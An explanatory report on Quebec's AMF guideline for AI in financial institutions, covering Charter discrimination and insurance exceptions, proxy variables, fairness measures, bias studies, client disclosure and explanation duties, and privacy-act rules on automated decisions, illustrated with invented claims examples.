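Social condition matters particularly in finance because courts have applied this ground of discrimination to people who receive social assistance. A lender can ask whether an applicant can repay a loan, but it takes a legal risk if its model refuses everyone on social assistance regardless of their finances.

An institution can discriminate without intending to. Under the English text of *The Québec Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms*, discrimination exists where a distinction "has the effect of nullifying or impairing" a person's equal rights. This makes proxies for protected characteristics a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

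Under section 12, nobody may discriminate by refusing a contract for goods or services ordinarily offered to the public. Under section 13, a discriminatory clause in a contract has no effect. A victim can seek an end to the discrimination and compensation, and a court can add punitive damages if the interference was unlawful and intentional. These rules already apply to AI. The law firm Lavery expects a business operating a discriminatory AI system in Quebec to be exposed to legal action even without AI-specific regulation.

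The AMF's use of "should" can therefore be misleading, because institutions must obey the Charter even though they may have some choice about how they keep their lists.

### The exception for insurers

Insurers may use some of the prohibited grounds to assess risk. The National Assembly of Québec's *An Act to amend the Charter of human rights and freedoms* (1996) introduced section 20.1, which covers insurance and pension contracts and various benefit and retirement plans. In these contracts and plans, treating people differently by age, sex or civil status is not discrimination if the practice is "warranted" and rests on "a risk determination factor based on actuarial data". The section also provides that "the use of health as a risk determination factor does not constitute discrimination".

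An insurer may therefore distinguish by age, sex or civil status only if actuarial data link the characteristic to the risk and its use of the characteristic is warranted (*légitime* in French). Quebec's human rights commission, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse (CDPDJ), summarizes the rule more loosely. Its *Your rights in juridical acts (contracts, insurance policies)* says such distinctions are acceptable if the insurer uses the information to evaluate risk. An insurer that relied on this summary could overlook both conditions.

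The exception has limits that are easy to miss when an insurer reuses data across AI systems:

- It does not cover ethnic origin, religion, language or social condition, however well they predict claims.
- It does not cover loans. A lender cannot justify charging men more by showing that they default more often.
- It covers factors that determine risk. If a pricing model charged 70-year-olds more because they rarely compare prices, it would be using age to predict loyalty, and the exception probably would not apply.
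- The same reasoning makes it doubtful that a fraud model could use a client's sex, since the model judges the client's honesty and not the chance of a fire or an accident.

It is also unclear whether a pattern found by a machine-learning model counts as actuarial data. An actuary can produce a table of accident rates by age, but a model may combine age with 300 other variables in ways that no table shows. The insurer would then struggle to prove how much age contributed to a particular premium.

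In its *Mémoire à la Commission des institutions sur le projet de loi 133* (1996), the CDPDJ argued for a stricter exception that would require insurers to prove that a distinction was reasonably necessary. They would have had to show that the characteristic caused the difference in risk and that they had no other way to assess that risk. The CDPDJ objected to smaller monthly pensions for women, which actuaries justified by women's longer lives, and to the use of sex and civil status in car insurance. The National Assembly kept the word *légitime* and did not adopt the CDPDJ's test.

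### Should price follow risk?

The actuarial argument for such distinctions is that insurance works badly when prices don't reflect risk. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers, and half of them cost $400 a year in claims while the other half cost $800. Ignoring expenses, it could break even by charging everyone $600. But a competitor that could tell the groups apart would offer the lower-risk drivers $450, and they would leave. The first insurer would then collect $600 from drivers who cost $800, and would have to raise its price or lose money. The drivers who cost $400 could also reasonably object to paying an extra $200 for other people's accidents.

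The Supreme Court of Canada accepted a version of this argument in a 1992 case under Ontario law. Zurich Insurance had charged Michael Bates more for car insurance because of his age, sex and marital status. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human rights issues in insurance*, the majority ruled that charging more on such grounds is reasonable if it follows sound and accepted insurance practice and there is no practical alternative. Zurich had statistics showing that young male drivers had more accidents, and in 1983 it had no usable statistics for another method. But the majority warned that the industry "must strive to avoid setting premiums based on enumerated grounds".

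The two dissenting judges replied that an insurer should show a causal connection, not just a correlation, and that being male does not itself cause accidents. They also pointed out that insurers already priced policies for drivers over 25 by distance driven and accident history, and they saw no evidence that this could not work for younger drivers.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Consultation report* records that Ontario's car insurers continued to defend the traditional factors after the ruling. An Ontario tribunal later sided with an insurer in an age discrimination case. Denis Olorenshaw, a 92-year-old driver, had complained that his quote was $250 higher than that of his 62-year-old daughter, who had the same address and an identical vehicle. CTV News' *Ontario can charge elderly drivers higher premiums, tribunal rules* reports that the tribunal based its decision on evidence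 that older drivers have a higher crash risk.

These cases do not settle how a Quebec court would read "warranted", because section 20.1 does not mention practical alternatives. But better data strengthen the dissenting judges' argument. An insurer can now measure braking and speed with a phone or a device in the car, so it has less need to estimate risk from a driver's age. These data can also contain proxies. For instance, if an insurer penalizes driving at 3 a.m. and many night-shift workers belong to one ethnic group, the time of driving can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

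Competitors are also less of a threat than they seem, because when a law bans a factor for every insurer, no competitor can use it. The actuarial argument is most convincing for voluntary products such as life insurance, where people who know they are ill have more reason to buy. It is less convincing for mandatory car insurance, since low-risk drivers cannot opt out.

### Discrimination without seeing the group

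Proxies were a concern in insurance before modern AI. In 1997 an Ontario insurer proposed to base car insurance prices partly on credit card ownership, bankruptcy, and the stability of a client's job and home. The Ontario Human Rights Commission warned that these factors might discriminate by marital status and disadvantage women, young people and recent immigrants. The insurer withdrew its proposal before a hearing. The Chambre de l’assurance raises a similar concern about AI pricing models, which may contain variables indirectly linked to income or where a client lives.

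In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 loan applicants, 800 from ethnic group A and 200 from group B. One postal zone has 80 applicants from group A and 120 from group B. The lender's model has no data on ethnicity, but it has learned from past defaults to refuse everyone in that zone. It therefore refuses 10% of group A and 60% of group B.

The lender notices this and deletes the postal zone. But the model's data still includes the branch each applicant uses. Of the applicants from the zone, 90% use the same branch, as do 5% of applicants from elsewhere. When the lender retrains the model, the branch helps to predict the same past defaults, so the model starts to refuse everyone who uses that branch.

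| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants in the postal zone | 80 | 120 |
| Refusals based on the zone | 80 (10%) | 120 (60%) |
| Refusals based on the branch | 108 (13.5%) | 112 (56%) |

Deleting the zone has barely narrowed the gap. The lender could delete the branch too, but the model might then rely on the shops where applicants use their cards. A combination of harmless-looking variables can also reveal information that none of them reveals alone.

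The lender cannot delete every variable that differs between the groups, because income and existing debt probably differ too, and it needs them to judge whether someone can repay. It could instead check whether the branch predicts defaults within each group. If applicants at that branch default no more often than other applicants in the same group, and this is true of both groups, the branch is only a proxy for group membership and belongs on the list. If the branch predicts defaults within both groups, it contains other information, and the lender should look for a more direct measure of it, such as recent job losses. Passing this check would not settle the legal question, because even a variable that predicts defaults well can have a discriminatory effect.

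### Looking for bias without the data

To run this check, the lender has to know who belongs to which group. Institutions usually know a client's age and often the client's sex, but they have little reason to record religion, sexual orientation or ethnic origin. An institution that collected this information to detect bias would expose its clients to the risk that someone steals or misuses it. It would also have to do a privacy impact assessment, which BLG notes is mandatory when an AI system involves personal information.

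An institution could estimate which group people belong to from their names or neighbourhoods, but errors in those estimates can hide bias. Suppose a different model refuses 10% of group A and 30% of group B, wherever they live. If the lender assumed that everyone in the postal zone belonged to group B and everyone else to group A, it would calculate refusal rates of 22% for group B and 12% for group A, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of the real 20.

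A voluntary survey would give better information about the people who answered, though people who distrust the institution might not answer. An outside researcher could hold the survey data and return only the totals, so no underwriter could look up a client's religion.

Small institutions may also have too few applicants from a group to distinguish discrimination from chance. If a mutual insurer normally refuses 10% of applicants and has 25 from one group, it would expect to refuse two or three of them. Refusing five would be twice the normal rate, but chance alone would produce at least that many refusals about one time in ten. The insurer could combine several years of data or ask its federation to combine data from several mutuals.

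The AMF expects institutions to document the groups for which they monitor and correct bias, but it does not require them to cover every prohibited ground. An insurer could document age and sex, because it has data on them, and leave out ethnic origin even if the bias is there. The record would be more useful if it also named the groups the insurer could not check and explained why.

### When fairness measures conflict

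An institution that has the data must still decide which results would count as fair. A lender might want its approvals to be equally reliable, meaning that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. It might also want equal opportunity, meaning that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. A model can achieve one of these aims and fail badly at the other.

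Suppose a model gives each of the same 1,000 applicants a strong or a weak score. In both groups, 95% of applicants with strong scores and 60% of those with weak scores would repay. The lender approves only applicants with strong scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scores, approved | 700 | 100 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 665 (95%) | 95 (95%) |
| Weak scores, refused | 100 | 100 |
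| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 60 | 60 |
| Share of all reliable applicants refused | 8% | 39% |

Approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but an applicant in group B who would repay is almost five times as likely to be refused as one in group A. To give applicants who would repay the same chance of approval in both groups, the lender could approve about 79 of the group B applicants with weak scores. The share of approved applicants in group B who repay would then fall from 95% to about 80%. The lender could also achieve equal opportunity by refusing a third of the group A applicants with strong scores at random, which would keep approvals equally reliable but help nobody.

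Better software would not remove this conflict between measures of fairness unless its predictions were perfect. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), Chouldechova proved that if the predicted event is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model whose predictions are equally reliable for both groups must have a different rate of at least one kind of error in each. A lender's two kinds of error are refusing people who would repay and approving people who would not.

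The AMF does not choose a measure. Equal opportunity seems more important for a basic loan or compulsory insurance, because a wrongful refusal can seriously harm a client. Equally reliable approvals also protect clients, since a person who receives a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off. An institution should at least choose its measure before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one made the system look fair.

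### What studies have found

Most of the detailed research on lending comes from the United States, where lenders have to report the race and ethnicity of mortgage applicants. Canada has no comparable public record. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse et al., 2022) compared interest rates on mortgages for which another institution bore the risk of default. Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than other borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. At online lenders that relied on algorithms, the gaps were similar to those at other lenders for one major type of mortgage and smaller for another. Automation may therefore reduce discrimination in some markets, but an institution cannot assume that it will.

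A more accurate model can also widen the gap between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare traditional and machine learning predictions of default. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from machine learning, mainly because the model used legitimate variables more flexibly, and less because it could infer a borrower's race. A list of forbidden proxies would have done little to prevent this, so an institution also needs to compare results between groups.

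Two European studies found large price differences in insurance. *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (Fabris, Mishler and colleagues, 2021) compared quotes for drivers who differed only in details such as gender and birthplace. Both affected prices despite rules against their use, and in extreme cases a driver born in Laos would pay €1,000 more than one born in Milan. This was direct discrimination, which a list of forbidden factors could help prevent.

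*Discriminatory Pricing* (2022), a report by the British charity Citizens Advice, analysed 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had sought the charity's help with debt. People of colour paid £250 a year more on average. In areas where they made up more than half of the population, the difference was at least £280, and local rates of crime, accidents and deprivation did not explain it. The average may not hold for all drivers, since the sample included only people in debt, but the result for neighbourhoods resembles the example of the postal zone.

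Language models can discriminate too. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues turned 1,000 real US mortgage applications into 6,000 by changing the applicant's race and credit score. A language model recommended approval for about 95% of white applicants with a credit score of 640 and less than 80% of otherwise identical Black applicants. A Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

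That remedy may not work in practice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions and found that similar instructions stopped working once the test included realistic details, such as a description of the company. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. Lending differs from hiring, and newer models may behave differently, but an insurer cannot assume it knows which group a model will favour. It has to test the model with the instructions and documents it will use at work.

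### When the system reads free text

A list of forbidden variables suits a scoring model because the institution can delete each variable's column. A language model reads a claim as text, which has no such columns. A client might write, "The pipe burst while we were at the mosque, and my son's wheelchair was in the basement." The sentence suggests the client's religion and the son's disability, but the insurer needs to know when the pipe burst and whether it damaged the wheelchair.

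Software could remove names and obvious references to religion but would miss subtler clues. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models inferred candidates' race or gender from details such as the colleges they had attended. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the resulting bias, so an adjuster who read only that reasoning would not have noticed it.

For a language model, the list is more useful as a plan for testing. An insurer could take 200 old claims, change only the client's name or the reference to a mosque, and see how often the recommendation changed. It should run each version several times, because the model can give different answers to the same text. It could also compare claims written in fluent French with the same claims written by people still learning the language. If the model processed the learners' claims less accurately, it could put them at a disadvantage because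 of their language or national origin.

If the language model only extracted facts and the recommendation came from a separate formula, the list would be easier to apply, and explanations would be easier to check. But the insurer would still have to test the extraction, since the language model might describe the same facts less favourably for some clients.

### Correcting a system and reporting the problem

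When an institution finds that a system uses a discriminatory factor, it should modify the system without delay and document the correction. Suppose a home insurer discovers that its claims system treats older apartment buildings as a sign of fraud, and that many of their tenants are recent immigrants. Retraining the model might take six weeks, and using the system in the meantime would hardly be acting without delay. The insurer could turn off the fraud score immediately and have adjusters assess the files themselves.

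The insurer should then retest the system, because the model may replace the building's age with another proxy. The AMF no longer lists bias analysis among its examples of validation assessments, but without such an analysis the insurer could hardly show that its correction had worked.

The AMF also expects institutions to report on how they monitor, detect and correct systems that use discriminatory factors or proxies. The report should go in good time to the *instances pertinentes* ("appropriate bodies") according to the severity of the problem. Dentons noted that the draft had named senior management. The final wording could include a risk committee or the board, but it is unclear whether it could also include the AMF. An institution could decide in advance to send every report to the accountable executive, and those involving refusals of valid claims to the board as well.

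The AMF does not mention informing affected clients, although they may have a right to compensation under the Charter. They may never find out about the discrimination, because each client sees only one decision. A detailed report could help them prove their case, which gives the institution a reason to keep it vague. But an institution that knew about the problem and left the system unchanged would find it harder to argue that any later discrimination was unintentional, and it could face punitive damages.

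## What clients must be told

In sections 8.1 and 8.3 of the guideline, the AMF expects institutions to tell clients when they are dealing with an AI system, offer them the option of dealing with a person, label content that AI helped generate, and explain decisions that AI made or recommended. With an explanation, clients can often tell when an insurer has the facts of their claim wrong, though they rarely have enough information to notice discrimination. The AMF also expects an institution's code of ethics to suit its use of AI. FAIR Canada (2024), an investor advocacy group, supported the transparency and consumer protection practices in the AMF's earlier discussion paper.

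Some of these duties overlap with Quebec's privacy act, the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993, available on LégisQuébec). The act is binding and has much higher penalties, but it covers fewer decisions.

### The code of ethics

An institution's code of ethics should maintain high standards of ethics and integrity that are also relevant to its use of AI. The institution does not necessarily need a separate code, or even a chapter, on AI. The Chambre de l'assurance goes a little further and tells its members that institutions must integrate responsible AI use into their codes.

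A general rule such as "treat every claimant honestly" applies to a chatbot, but it may not help the employee who sets one up. Suppose a manager notices that clients with small claims often give up if the chatbot keeps them talking long enough. A rule against using any system to discourage valid claims would make it much harder to exploit that tendency.

The expectations about clients supplement the AMF's *Sound Commercial Practices Guideline*. In the 2021 consultation draft of that guideline, the AMF described business culture as one of the main influences on how employees behave and warned that a poor culture could seriously harm clients and even threaten an institution's solvency.

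### Notice that the client is dealing with AI

A financial institution should tell clients when a conversation begins that they are dealing with an AI system. The AMF applies this to written chats, audio, video and *tout autre mode de communication dynamique* ("any other dynamic mode of communication"). For example, a home insurer should notify a client who reports water damage to its website chatbot, and also one who phones and reaches a synthetic voice.

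The AMF does not prescribe the wording. "Hi, I'm Léo, and I'm here to help" would clearly not be enough, and "virtual assistant" might still leave some clients unsure. "You are chatting with an AI system, not an employee" would be clearer. BZ's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* reports that two Dutch regulators worry that customers mistake chatbots for people because many chatbots have personal names, use emojis and write informally.

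Some channels are harder to classify. If software answers Lise's emails within seconds, the exchange is arguably dynamic. If an employee sends Lise replies suggested by an AI system, she is communicating with a person, so the insurer need not give this notice. The replies should still have the note on generated content described below.

If the insurer collected Lise's information with technology that can profile her, for instance by assessing her finances or behaviour as she typed, the privacy act would also require it to tell her about the technology first.

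### Reaching a person in time

The insurer should also tell Lise that she can ask for help from a person acting on its behalf, and then make sure she gets that help *en temps utile* ("in good time"). The AMF doesn't set a specific time limit.

The most sensible reading is that help should arrive while it can still make a difference. Lise needs to know that evening whether the insurer will pay for an emergency plumber, but she could wait two days for a call to correct the spelling of her street. The insurer could promise that clients will speak to a person within 30 minutes if damage is getting worse, within one business day for other questions, and always before any deadline the client faces.

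A mutual insurer with 40 employees cannot keep adjusters on duty all night. It could probably share an emergency line with other mutuals under the principle of proportionality, but it would have trouble justifying a chatbot as clients' only contact from Friday evening to Monday morning.

Clients also have to be able to find the person. The Dutch regulators noted that companies' contact pages increasingly lead straight to a chatbot, which can shut out people with visual impairments or limited computer skills. *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), from Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, describes a related problem. The Commission took part in a 2024 international study that found at least one manipulative design in 97% of the websites and apps examined. The Commission is concerned with privacy choices, but an insurer could use the same designs to hide the button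 for reaching an employee.

The AMF does not specify what the person must be able to do. A call-centre contractor who can only read Léo's answers aloud acts on the insurer's behalf and would arguably satisfy the wording, but Lise would be no better off.

### The note on generated content

Lise writes to Léo that a pipe burst next to the floor drain. Léo writes in a summary for the claims department that water came up through the floor drain. Based on the summary, the claims system recommends a refusal, because Lise's policy excludes sewer backup. Marc, an adjuster, reads the summary and agrees. He writes a refusal letter and asks an AI tool to correct it.

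The AMF expects a note on *tout contenu généré avec la participation d'un SIA* ("any content generated with the participation of an AIS"). The note should be prominent enough and available to both clients and the institution's representatives. Léo's summary should therefore have one too, and it might be more useful there than on the letter, because it could prompt Marc to check the original chat.

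It is less clear whether Marc's letter needs a note. Décary-Kostiw and colleagues describe the expectation as covering content generated "by" an AI system, which would exclude a letter Marc wrote himself. BLG writes "with the help of", which is closer to the French. But the French text also refers to content that was "generated", and a tool that only fixes two commas generates almost nothing. If the tool rewrote the paragraph giving the reason for the refusal, it helped generate the content.

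An institution could add a note only when the AI tool supplied or changed meaning. It would then label a new sentence, a summary or a translation, but not a spelling correction. The AMF has not endorsed this test, and a cautious institution might label everything. But if nearly every letter has the same note, clients will soon stop reading it.

A note that specifies which parts AI wrote would be more useful. Quebec's financial markets tribunal (Tribunal administratif des marchés financiers) requires a declaration in the first paragraph of a document prepared with AI. The example in its *Avis concernant l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle* identifies paragraphs 10 to 20 as written with AI. An insurer could similarly write that an AI system summarized the client's chat and that an adjuster wrote the rest.

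The English version of the Chambre de l'assurance's article on the guideline ends with a note that it was "translated with the assistance of AI and carefully reviewed by human editors", yet one of its 11 key takeaways is still partly in French. A general note like this discloses how the Chambre produced the text, but readers still have to check the text itself. The AMF might also not consider a note at the very end prominent enough.

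Insurance Portal's *Advisors must manage the risks of artificial intelligence* describes a guide that tells financial advisers to get a client's explicit consent before recording a conversation. A note on the AI summary of a phone call does not replace that consent.

### Explaining the refusal

When an AI system makes a decision about a client, or recommends one to someone acting for the institution, the institution should explain the decision clearly and simply. Marc made the final decision about Lise's claim, but he acted on the system's recommendation, so under the guideline the insurer owes her an explanation even if she does not ask for one.

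Here are two invented letters that the insurer might send her.

**Inadequate explanation (invented):**

> After fully analyzing your file, we regret that your claim does not meet the criteria of your policy. Our systems use many factors to ensure that we treat all clients fairly. Thank you for your understanding.

**Adequate explanation (invented):**

> An AI tool helped to write this letter, and I have checked it.
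>
> We are refusing your claim of $8,400 for water damage on June 8. Your policy covers water from a burst pipe. It does not cover water that comes up through a drain, because you did not buy sewer backup coverage. Our AI assistant's summary of your chat says that the water came up through the floor drain. An AI system recommended a refusal for that reason, and I agreed after reading the summary.
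>
> If the summary is wrong, please call me at the number below. A photograph or a plumber's invoice would help, and I can change the decision.
>
> Marc Bélanger, claims adjuster

The inadequate letter is simple enough, but it contains nothing Lise can dispute. The adequate letter shows her that the insurer is wrong about where the water came from, so she can send the plumber's invoice the same day.

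Marc also discloses in his letter that an AI system recommended the decision. The AMF's guideline calls for an explanation of the decision but doesn't specifically require this disclosure, so if Marc had written the letter without any tool, he could arguably have left the system out. But one of the AMF's principles of trustworthy AI is that an institution discloses its use of a system, and Lise might not think to question the summary if she didn't know that software wrote it.

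### When nobody can fully explain the model

The AMF asks institutions to explain the decision to the client, which is easier than explaining the model. A client whose insurance claim is refused needs the policy clause, the facts the insurer relied on and a way to correct them, but does not need to know how a language model processes text. If the insurer cannot find a clause and facts that justify the refusal without the AI system, it should not refuse the claim.

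Decisions based on a score are harder to explain, because no clause determines whether someone is a good credit risk. A lender could tell an applicant that she scored 41 and needed 55, that recent missed payments and high card balances lowered her score the most, and that it cannot calculate exactly how much each one contributed. This explanation is incomplete but honest, provided the lender has tested whether those factors change the score.

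Section 8.3 of the AMF's guideline makes no exception for fraud, although institutions may want to say less about fraud models in case people learn from the explanation how to avoid detection. Telling a client only that "our system flagged your file" would not be an explanation. An insurer could instead say that the repair invoice is dated before the accident, without revealing everything else its model checks.

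### Section 12.1 of the privacy act

The privacy act has its own rules for automated decisions. They apply to businesses generally, including financial institutions.

| | Guideline, section 8.3 | Privacy act, section 12.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those an AI system makes or recommends | Those based exclusively on automated processing of personal information, with or without AI |
| People covered | Clients | Any individual the decision concerns |
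| What the institution explains | The decision, clearly and simply, without waiting for a request | That the decision was automated; on request, the information used, the reasons, the main factors and parameters, and the right to correct the information |
| Access to a person | Someone who acts for the institution, in good time | An employee who can review the decision and to whom the individual can submit observations |
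| Enforcement | AMF | Commission d'accès à l'information |
| Penalties | None for ignoring the guideline itself, but penalties for disobeying an AMF order | Up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The guideline and section 12.1 cover different cases. If a spreadsheet with fixed factors automatically refused an applicant, section 12.1 would apply even though the spreadsheet is not an AI system. If an AI system recommended refusing a claim from an incorporated shop and an adjuster agreed, only the guideline would apply, both because a person made the decision and because section 12.1 concerns information about individuals.

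Section 12.1 also applies to approvals. An insurer that automatically pays claims under $1,000, for example, must tell those clients that the decision was automated.

Lise probably falls outside section 12.1 because Marc reviewed her file. Caron's *Law 25* (named after the 2021 reform that added the section) defines exclusively automated decisions as those made "without any human involvement". Read literally, this definition would let an insurer avoid section 12.1 by having an adjuster click "accept" on every recommendation. A regulator or court might well decide that such a click is not real involvement. Under the guideline, the insurer should explain the decision whether or not section 12.1 applies, which makes this workaround less useful.

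But unlike section 12.1, the guideline does not mention a right to submit observations or to have someone reconsider the decision. The simplest solution for an insurer is to give every client the section 12.1 information whenever a system made or recommended the decision, and to name an employee who can change the decision. Marc's letter does most of this.

Under Quebec's privacy act (LégisQuébec text updated to December 11, 2025), a person designated by the Commission can penalize a company that does not inform the individual or let them submit observations. The maximum penalty is $10 million, or 2% of turnover for companies with turnover above $500 million. The company must first receive a notice and a chance to respond. It can avoid the penalty if the Commission accepts its undertaking to fix the problem and the company carries it out.

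The act's list of offences does not include a breach of section 12.1 by name, but it does include disobeying an order of the Commission. A company that disobeys one faces a fine of $15,000 to $25 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover if that is greater. The maximum fine for an insurer's first failure to obey an AMF order is $2 million. Individuals can complain to the Commission, even anonymously. If a company injures them by violating their rights under the act, intentionally or through gross fault, a court must award at least $1,000 in punitive damages.

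The act also requires a company to ensure that personal information is accurate when the company uses it to make a decision, and to keep that information for at least a year afterwards. Both duties apply whether a person or a machine decides, so Léo's mistake about the drain could be a privacy problem as well as a bad claims decision.

### Privacy impact assessments

The AMF does not mention privacy impact assessments in the guideline, but the privacy act requires one for any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that involves personal information. The insurer therefore needed one for Léo and one for the claims system. It had to consult its privacy officer from the start, and the officer could suggest measures such as employee training.

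The amount of work depends on how sensitive the information is, how much there is, what the company will use it for, and how it will be stored and distributed. For Léo, the assessment might cover whether the supplier keeps clients' chats or trains its models on them, and who can read them. It should also cover the summaries, since an insurer that kept only the summary of Lise's chat could not find out what she wrote.

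The Commission d'accès à l'information wants the law to specify that an assessment must cover legal compliance, risks to privacy and other rights, and measures to reduce those risks. For AI systems that make automated decisions about people, it also recommends analysing the algorithm's impact. This would bring the assessment closer to the AMF's expectations about bias and explainability, and an institution could reasonably address both in one document.

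The act does not specifically list a missing assessment among the breaches that can lead to an administrative penalty, and the Commission has asked the government to add it. In the meantime, the Commission can order a company to fix the problem and prosecute the company if it disobeys. Section 3.3 does not require the company to show the assessment to clients, so even a good one helps them only indirectly.

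### Do notices and explanations help?

Explanations can help people contest decisions, but more information does not always help. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a paper from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an online experiment on credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. The experiment tested whether participants given different kinds of explanation could spot errors caused by incorrect data about the borrower or by flaws in the algorithm's logic.

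The kind of explanation significantly affected how well participants judged the algorithm's decisions. Listing the data that the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped participants challenge flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of an explanation, because clients may feel better informed and still overlook a mistake.

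The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that 87.5% of judgements in a pre-test were correct, and that the researchers then made the main experiment more complex. They designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they chose. They also lowered the significance level from the usual 5% to about 1.7% for each of the three main comparisons, which makes a chance result less likely. However, people who judge a credit decision in an online experiment have less at stake than a client with a flooded basement.

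Lise's problem was incorrect data. If the insurer had sent her a list of 30 facts from her file, she might have missed "source of water: floor drain". Marc's letter puts the fact next to its consequence, which probably makes an error easier to see, though the FCA did not test a letter like his.

The Commission d'accès à l'information also doubts that giving people information and control over their data protects privacy well enough. It points to biases in how people decide, the large number of digital practices and the imbalance of power between individuals and organizations. It recommends simple summaries of privacy policies and information "just in time", at the moment of a choice. This is the Commission's judgment, not the result of an experiment on AI notices, but it suggests that telling Lise about Léo when the chat opens is better than telling her in a paragraph of the policy she signed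 three years earlier.

People can also rely on a disclosure they misunderstand. In another online experiment, on the cost of credit, the FCA found that participants understood annual percentage rates poorly. Many still assumed that a lower rate meant a lower total cost, although the total also depends on how long the borrower takes to repay. Clients could similarly assume, for instance, that a decision with an AI label must be neutral, or that it must be wrong.

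Institutions could test their own letters before May 2027. An insurer might send each volunteer one of two versions of a refusal letter containing a deliberate mistake, and count how many find it. If 60% found it in one version and 70% in the other, the insurer would need about 350 volunteers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small mutual could not easily recruit that many, but its federation might be able to. Even having ten clients read a draft aloud would reveal the sentences that nobody understands.

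## What changed between the draft and the final text

The AMF removed a good deal of detail from the guideline after the 2025 consultation. It cut the separate roles for risk managers and internal auditors and a rule about data copied from websites. The final text also no longer names bias analysis as part of validation. The AMF added an expectation about monitoring and stated explicitly that the guideline covers every use of AI.

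The basic design did not change. The July 2025 draft already used the OECD's definition of an AI system, and DWW's description of the draft covers the same main subjects: governance, risk management, classification based on risk, the life cycle and the fair treatment of clients. The draft also called for a risk rating for every system and one senior executive accountable for all of them. BLG (2025) reports nearly the same expectations in the draft about what employees who write or apply AI policies should know.

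The table sets law firms' descriptions of the draft beside the AMF's final French text.

| Subject | Draft | Source for the draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge of a system | A designated manager for each AI system | BLG | The owners of the system's models |
| Risk management function | A part in validation, in classifying risks and in managing their sources | BLG | No specific role |
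| Internal audit | Its own duties | Dentons | Not mentioned |
| Factors in the risk rating | A longer list | Dentons | The ratings of the models, plus a few optional examples |
| Review of the rating | Every year | DWW | Regularly, on a schedule that depends on risk |
| Data copied from websites | Worsen the rating | BLG | Not mentioned |
| Validation | Includes analyses of bias and discrimination | BLG | Four other assessments as examples; bias and discrimination remain among the risks behind the triggers |
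| Monitoring | A list of items to monitor | BLG | Standards that the institution sets for each level of risk |
| Reports on discriminatory factors | To senior management | Dentons | To the appropriate bodies, depending on severity |

### One manager per system, or one owner per model

In the draft, the manager of an AI system was responsible for it throughout its life cycle and reported to the accountable executive. In the final text, the AMF puts model owners in charge of their systems and has them keep the executive informed.

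This change doesn't affect a system with a single model. But where several models work together, as in the home insurer's claims system, the draft would have determined who is responsible for the whole system, while the final text lets the institution choose.

The change saves institutions some work because they already need model owners under the Model Risk Management Guideline and don't have to create a second set of positions. Annex 1 still calls for one person who is fully responsible for a system, so an institution that keeps the draft's arrangement would also be following the final text.

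### Risk managers and internal auditors

The draft gave specific tasks to an institution's risk management function, the team that checks how the business units handle risk. According to BLG, the team would help validate AI systems, develop a risk taxonomy (a common set of categories for risks) and manage the sources of risk. Without a common taxonomy, the claims department might record an invented policy clause as a "hallucination" while customer service records the same fault as a "data error", and the institution might not notice that both departments have the same problem.

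The AMF still expects institutions to list their important AI risks and assess them as a whole, but it no longer specifies who should do this. A mutual insurer with 40 employees may have no separate risk team, so the final wording is easier for it to apply. But in a large group, the department that wants to use a system could define the categories others use to judge that system.

According to Torys' *AMF Publishes Draft Guideline On AI Use By Financial Institutions* (2025), the draft's duties for the board and senior management included a risk policy and internal audits. The final text includes neither among their specific duties, although it still lists policies among the governance documents an institution needs.

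These cuts probably removed more than duplicate material, although the Governance Guideline still covers risk management and internal audit in general. BLG noted in 2025 that the draft went beyond the AMF's other publications in describing what the board, senior management, risk managers and auditors should do. A general duty to audit doesn't ensure that anyone audits AI. For example, if an insurer's auditors had time for eight audits a year, they could spend several years on capital, payroll and cybersecurity before they looked at a claims model.

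During the earlier consultation on best practices, IAI Canada, which represents internal auditors, had encouraged the AMF to use auditors' expertise in designing an AI strategy for the financial sector. The auditors had a professional interest in this, but they are also independent of the departments that use the systems.

### Fewer rules about the rating

Under the draft, a system's risk rating had to be higher if it used secondary data obtained through web scraping, which means using software to copy information from websites. For instance, an insurer might copy photographs from property listings to estimate the value of clients' kitchens. The photographs could be ten years old, the photographer might own the copyright, and the clients probably never expected their insurer to study them, so raising the system's risk rating would make sense.

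The rule would have worked less well for language models, whose developers train them largely on text from the web. If it covered data scraped by a developer, it would have raised the risk rating of almost every tool built on such a model. Suppose an insurer rates a meeting summarizer 2 out of 5, a claims system 4 and a client-service agent 5, and all three use language models. If scraped data added one point, up to the maximum of 5, the ratings would become 3, 5 and 5. The summarizer would need more checks for no good reason, and the claims system and the agent would have the same rating even though the insurer had considered the agent riskier.

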